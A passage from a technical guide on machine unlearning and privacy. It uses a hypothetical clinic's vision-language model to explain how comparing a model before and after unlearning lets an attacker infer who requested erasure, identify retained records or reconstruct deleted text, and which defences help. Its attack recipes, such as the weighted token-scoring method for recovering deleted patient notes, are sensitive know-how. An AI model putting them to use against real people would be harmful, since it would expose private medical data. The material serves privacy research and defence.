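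The benchmark also includes questions about each subject with and without a picture. After unlearning with RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered only 2.5% of multiple-choice questions with pictures, but 83.9% of those that gave the subject's name. RMU had broken the link between the picture and the knowledge without removing the knowledge. A clinic whose model links names to diagnoses would therefore need to test it with both kinds of question.

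GEMMU's weakness is that it rewards low scores on forgotten subjects without comparing them to a retain-only model. It has no such model because nobody can retrain a large model without all its training data about a landmark. Gradient difference ranked first on LLaVA, scoring 4.3% on multiple-choice questions with pictures and 0% on those without. If the questions have four options, guessing would score 25%. A model that scores zero is either avoiding the right answer, which would help an attacker identify that answer, or no longer giving valid answers about the subject.

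### Placing a leakage score between two reference models

The same Min-K% scores can support opposite rankings, depending on what counts as good. One way to avoid this is to place each score $S$ on a scale set by the fine-tuned model and the retain-only model:

$$\text{position} = \frac{S_{\text{unlearned}} - S_{\text{retain-only}}}{S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

A position of 1 means that the score hasn't moved since fine-tuning, 0 means that it matches the retain-only model, and a negative value means that unlearning went too far. Applied to the results of Bhaila and colleagues, this gives:

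| Method | Min-K% score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 4.6 | −0.46 |
| KL minimisation | 5.7 | −0.42 |
| Gradient difference | 6.2 | −0.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.3 | −0.36 |
| CAGUL | 14.9 | −0.07 |
| Instruction to refuse | 57.6 | 1.54 |

If lower is better, refusal training is the best method and CAGUL the worst of the five that involve training. Ranking those five by closeness to the retain-only model exactly reverses their order.

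The score best exposes false forgetting when the position stays well above zero even though the model has stopped giving the answer. This requires a clear gap between the two reference models and a score that covers the private fact itself. KL minimisation on LLaVA-Phi is probably a case of false forgetting, since its keyword score, its Min-K% score and the statistical test all suggest that knowledge remains. The instruction to refuse is an even clearer case, because the model kept answering.

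The scale is much less useful for choosing between methods that all score below zero, or when the gap between the reference models is small. BakLLaVA's membership advantage on MMBench was higher for the retain-only model than for the original, so the scale would be reversed. A developer should check utility first, because a model with ruined utility can score near zero by accident, as LLaVA-Phi did after gradient ascent.

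Because the position is an average, it can be exactly zero even when the model retains information about some patients and does suspiciously badly on others. A per-example attack can detect both effects.

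## What can be learned by comparing a model before and after unlearning

The tests described so far involve either the unlearned model alone or a comparison with models trained for that purpose. Someone who used the clinic's model before a patient asked for erasure can also compare the unlearned model with the earlier version. If the answer about one person's record changes sharply while the answers about other people stay the same, the clinic probably removed that person's record.

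Suppose an insurer has two people's X-rays and knows both diagnoses. The old model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.92 for the first person and 0.90 for the second. The new model gives 0.61 and 0.89. The old probabilities alone are weak evidence because both X-rays may be easy to read, and 0.61 alone is an ordinary result for a stranger's X-ray. Subtracting the new probabilities from the old cancels whatever makes an X-ray easy for both models, as in calibration against the base model. The probability fell by 0.31 for the first person and 0.01 for the second, so the insurer can infer that the clinic had trained on the first person's record and then removed it, probably because the person asked.

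### The first attack on two versions

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attack that compares a model before and after unlearning. It targets classifiers that return a probability for every class. The attacker trains a shadow model on similar data, retrains it without one record, and repeats this for many records. The attacker then queries both versions about the deleted records and about records that neither version trained on, and uses the outputs to train another classifier to tell the two groups apart.

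The researchers tried five ways of giving that classifier the two lists of probabilities. They placed the lists side by side, subtracted one from the other, did both again after sorting the classes by the old model's probabilities, and used only the Euclidean distance between the lists. Sorting helped, and subtraction worked better on models that were about as accurate on new data as on their training data. Side-by-side lists worked better on overfitted models, where the old model's confidence is already a strong clue.

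Each target model was trained on 5,000 records, and its unlearned version was retrained from scratch without one of those records. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data.

| Model and data | Accuracy gap (points) | AUC, old model only | AUC, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Instagram check-ins | 6.9 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
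| Decision tree, census records | 1.9 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Small neural network, census records | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Small neural network, Instagram check-ins | 25.5 | 0.553 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 photographs | 38.3 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack's success is relatively independent of overfitting. That fits the first two rows but not the neural networks, where the AUC rises with the accuracy gap. Randomness in training is a likely reason. Fitting a logistic regression twice to the same data gives nearly the same model, so the deletion causes almost all of the change. Two neural networks trained on identical data already differ, which makes the effect of one record harder to detect. The clinic's VLM is a neural network, so the last four rows are the better guide. The single-model column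 may understate what an attacker could learn from the old model alone, because it comes from a population attack that predates LiRA.

### Why retraining doesn't prevent it

Every unlearned model in the table is a retain-only model, so it contains nothing from the deleted record. The original model does, and comparing the two exposes the difference. The (ε, δ) definition does not protect against this comparison, because it does not cover an attacker who also has the original model. Even with ε at zero, the insurer would see the drop from 0.92 to 0.61.

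Retraining may even expose people more than approximate unlearning does. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared retraining with four approximate methods on a text classifier built from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. They counted how many deleted texts an attacker could identify while making only one mistake. With 64 texts and the change in loss as the score, the average was 27.6 after retraining and 4.7 after gradient ascent. With the change in plain probability as the score, the order reversed, with 4.6 after retraining and 14.3 after gradient ascent. An attacker who sees the probability can compute either score. If each method is judged by the most damaging of the three scores they tried, retraining is still the most exposed, but negative preference optimisation is close, at 21.8.

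Deleting several records at once makes each one harder to detect. When Chen and colleagues removed 10 of 5,000 check-in records together, the attack's AUC against logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842. A clinic could therefore process erasure requests in batches, although the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", which limits how long it can wait.

They also tested four defences on the same kind of model. Returning only the highest probability hardly helped, with AUCs still around 0.95. Returning only the predicted class brought the AUC close to 0.5, and so did differential privacy. Temperature scaling, which makes the model less overconfident, lowered it to between 0.61 and 0.65. The predicted-class defence has no close equivalent for a VLM that drafts reports, because a report contains many words that can change between versions.

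### Learning about people who stayed

A comparison can also show who is still in the training data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, deleting one record exposed the retained ones only slightly, with AUCs below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger results from deleting 5% of the training data at once. The attacker is a user who requests the deletion and queries the model before and after, supposedly to check that it worked, but uses the answers to infer whether other people's records are still in the training data.

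The attack relies on retained images keeping their high confidence while the confidence on unseen images shifts. For each image it takes the new probability of the correct label minus the old one, $\Delta$, and rescales it:

$$\phi(\Delta) = \ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$$

If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98 for a retained image and from 0.70 to 0.50 for an unseen image, $\phi$ is −0.02 for the first and −0.41 for the second. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores of retained images in shadow models and another to the scores of unseen images, then assigns each target image to the more likely group. This is a population attack because it uses the same two distributions for every image.

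The table shows how often the attack was right about 500 retained and 500 unseen images after retraining. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Model and data | Old model only | New model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| ALL-CNN, SVHN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

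These models were easy to attack because all of them classified their training images with 100% accuracy. Something besides the deletion may have changed between versions. The ResNet-18's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images fell from 81% to 67% after retraining, a large drop for removing 5% of the data. But such a change can't explain the whole effect, since on SVHN accuracy fell by less than one point and having the second version still improved the attack by about 12 points.

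It is less clear that unlearning is the cause. Two networks that both fit the same training images perfectly will agree on those images and disagree more on others, even if no data was deleted. Retraining on the full dataset with a new random seed, then running the same attack, would show how much the deletion adds to the attack's success. If it adds little, any routine update of the clinic's model would expose the remaining patients in the same way.

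Differential privacy reduced the attack's success rate to between 49% and 54%, but cut the models' accuracy on new images by 33% to 43%. Stopping training after 10 epochs instead of 200 gave a better trade-off in one case, ALL-CNN on SVHN, where it lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 63% and reduced accuracy by about five points. On CIFAR-10, stopping early reduced ALL-CNN's accuracy by almost 20 points and left the attack's success rate at 81%.

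### Forgotten, retained or unseen

The attack in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, from May 2026, sorts examples into all three groups at once. It uses only the two probabilities of the correct label, either as they are or as a difference and a sum. Three invented patients show why one number isn't enough:

| Record | Old model | New model | Old minus new | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
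| Forgotten | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 1.53 |
| Retained | 0.93 | 0.94 | −0.01 | 1.87 |
| Unseen | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.22 |

The difference identifies the forgotten record but hardly separates the retained record from the unseen one. The sum does separate them, but an unseen X-ray that is easy to read would also have a high sum, so the attack can mistake it for a retained one.

The attacker trains a shadow model, unlearns part of its data, and gives the resulting probabilities to a small neural network, which sorts images into three groups. Against a retrained ResNet-18, the attack sorted 92.5% of images correctly on TinyImageNet, 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and 59.3% on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs. Random guessing would sort 33.3% correctly. Chen and colleagues' features, adapted to three groups, gave accuracies of 86.4%, 62.1% and 51.1%, respectively.

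Two results qualify the earlier work. Chen and colleagues had recommended SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the one whose part contained the deleted record, because their attack was weaker against it. But the three-way attack did about as well against SISA as against full retraining, and reached 95.6% on TinyImageNet. The attack was much weaker when neither version of the model was strongly overfitted, correctly sorting only 37.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 41.2% of CINIC-10 images.

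The researchers repeated the attack on Pythia-70m, a small language model that they fine-tuned to classify text. The next table shows the defences they tested after retraining, on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and on Pythia-70m trained to rate sentiment. "Attack" is the share of examples that the attack sorted correctly, and "model" is the classifier's accuracy on new data.

| Defence | Images: attack | Images: model | Text: attack | Text: model |
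|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Return only the predicted class | 53.3% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 46.3% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% | 34.1% | 31.2% |

Dropout lowers accuracy by four or five points but greatly reduces leakage, and the researchers consider it the best compromise. The clinic has to apply it when training the old model, so it can't help a patient whose record was used to train a model that has already been released.

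The main tests used equal numbers of forgotten, retained and unseen examples, which overstates how well the attack would work in practice. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of forgotten patients and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, roughly what the CIFAR-100 result implies. If 5 of 1,000 candidates had asked for erasure, it would correctly flag 4 people and wrongly flag about 100. The researchers confirmed that accuracy falls when forgotten examples are rarer than the others.

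### Recovering the deleted text

With a model that writes text, the comparison can reveal what a record contained. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned text-only language models and then retrained them without 10% of the data. Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted text and continues it one token at a time, scoring each candidate token $t$ by

$$\log q(t) = \log p_{\text{new}}(t) + w\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(t) - \log p_{\text{new}}(t)\right]$$

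A $w$ above 1 exaggerates the difference between the versions. Suppose the old model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.40 and "sarcoidosis" 0.30, while the new model gives them 0.45 and 0.05. The old model alone would write "pneumonia". With $w = 2$, $q$ is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.36 for "pneumonia" and 1.8 for "sarcoidosis", so the attacker gets "sarcoidosis", the diagnosis that unlearning made less likely.

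In a test on synthetic patient notes, an attacker who knew details such as the patient's name and birth date completed 14% of the deleted notes exactly using the old model alone, 21% using both the old and retrained models, and none using the retrained model alone. The old model was therefore enough to recover most of these notes, but access to the retrained model as well increased the number recovered by half.

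An attacker with both sets of weights may not need to know how the deleted text begins. *TRACE* (2026) compares the models' embedding layers, which store a vector for every token. Approximate unlearning had changed only the vectors of tokens that occurred in the deleted texts, which gave the attacker a short list of words. The attack then assembled sentences that were predictable under the old model but not under the new one. On Llama-2 7B, with eight invented question–answer pairs deleted at a time, it recovered 90% to 96% of the pairs in full. After exact retraining, it recovered only a small fraction.

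LoRA usually leaves the embedding layer unchanged, so a clinic that used it would not reveal that list to the attacker. The attacker could still search the whole vocabulary using token probabilities. In a test on a smaller model, this search recovered 55% of the deleted texts, compared with 76% when the attacker had the list.

For image classifiers, *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) describes how to reconstruct deleted images from the difference in weights, and *UnlearnShield* (2026) proposes a defence.

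### What this means for a vision-language model

All these results come from classifiers or text-only language models. No one appears to have published a test that compares a VLM before and after unlearning to find out whose data the developer removed. The closest work, *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), examines whether forgotten knowledge comes back when someone adds hints to the question or fine-tunes the unlearned model.

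Such a test would be easy to run. An attacker with a patient's X-ray and report could compute the model's loss on the report before and after unlearning, then take the difference. The clinic's fine-tuned model would probably overfit less than classifiers trained for 200 epochs, which should weaken the signal, but if the patient had several scans, the attacker could average the differences across them.

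Some unlearning methods would make the comparison trivial. After refusal training, a model that used to answer questions about a patient replies that it cannot. Anyone who asked the same question before and after would notice the change, even without access to token probabilities. The same is true of CAGUL, which steers the model towards refusing.

### Who has both versions

If the clinic publishes its model's weights, it can't recall the first version from anyone who has downloaded it. The same is true if it releases LoRA adapters. The files are small, and both versions attach to the same public base model, so the attacker can run them side by side and ask new questions about any patient at any time.

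It is much harder to compare versions of a hosted model. Once the clinic replaces the model, outsiders can no longer query the old version and have only the answers they saved. An insurer who becomes curious about a patient after the deletion is too late to make the comparison. One who routinely submits every applicant's X-ray and stores the replies can make it, though possibly only from text, and a single saved reply may differ from a new one just because the model samples its words at random. The comparison would be even less reliable if the update also added new patients or switched to a newer base model.

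Business partners and staff may have better access than outsiders. Du and colleagues consider collaborators who receive the weights of each version, and *TRACE* notes that developers keep old versions for audits and in case they need to undo an update. The clinic also needs to keep the old model for a while, because an auditor should check that an attack can detect the patient's data in it. But that copy still contains whatever the model memorised about the patient, so the clinic should delete it and any backups after the audit.
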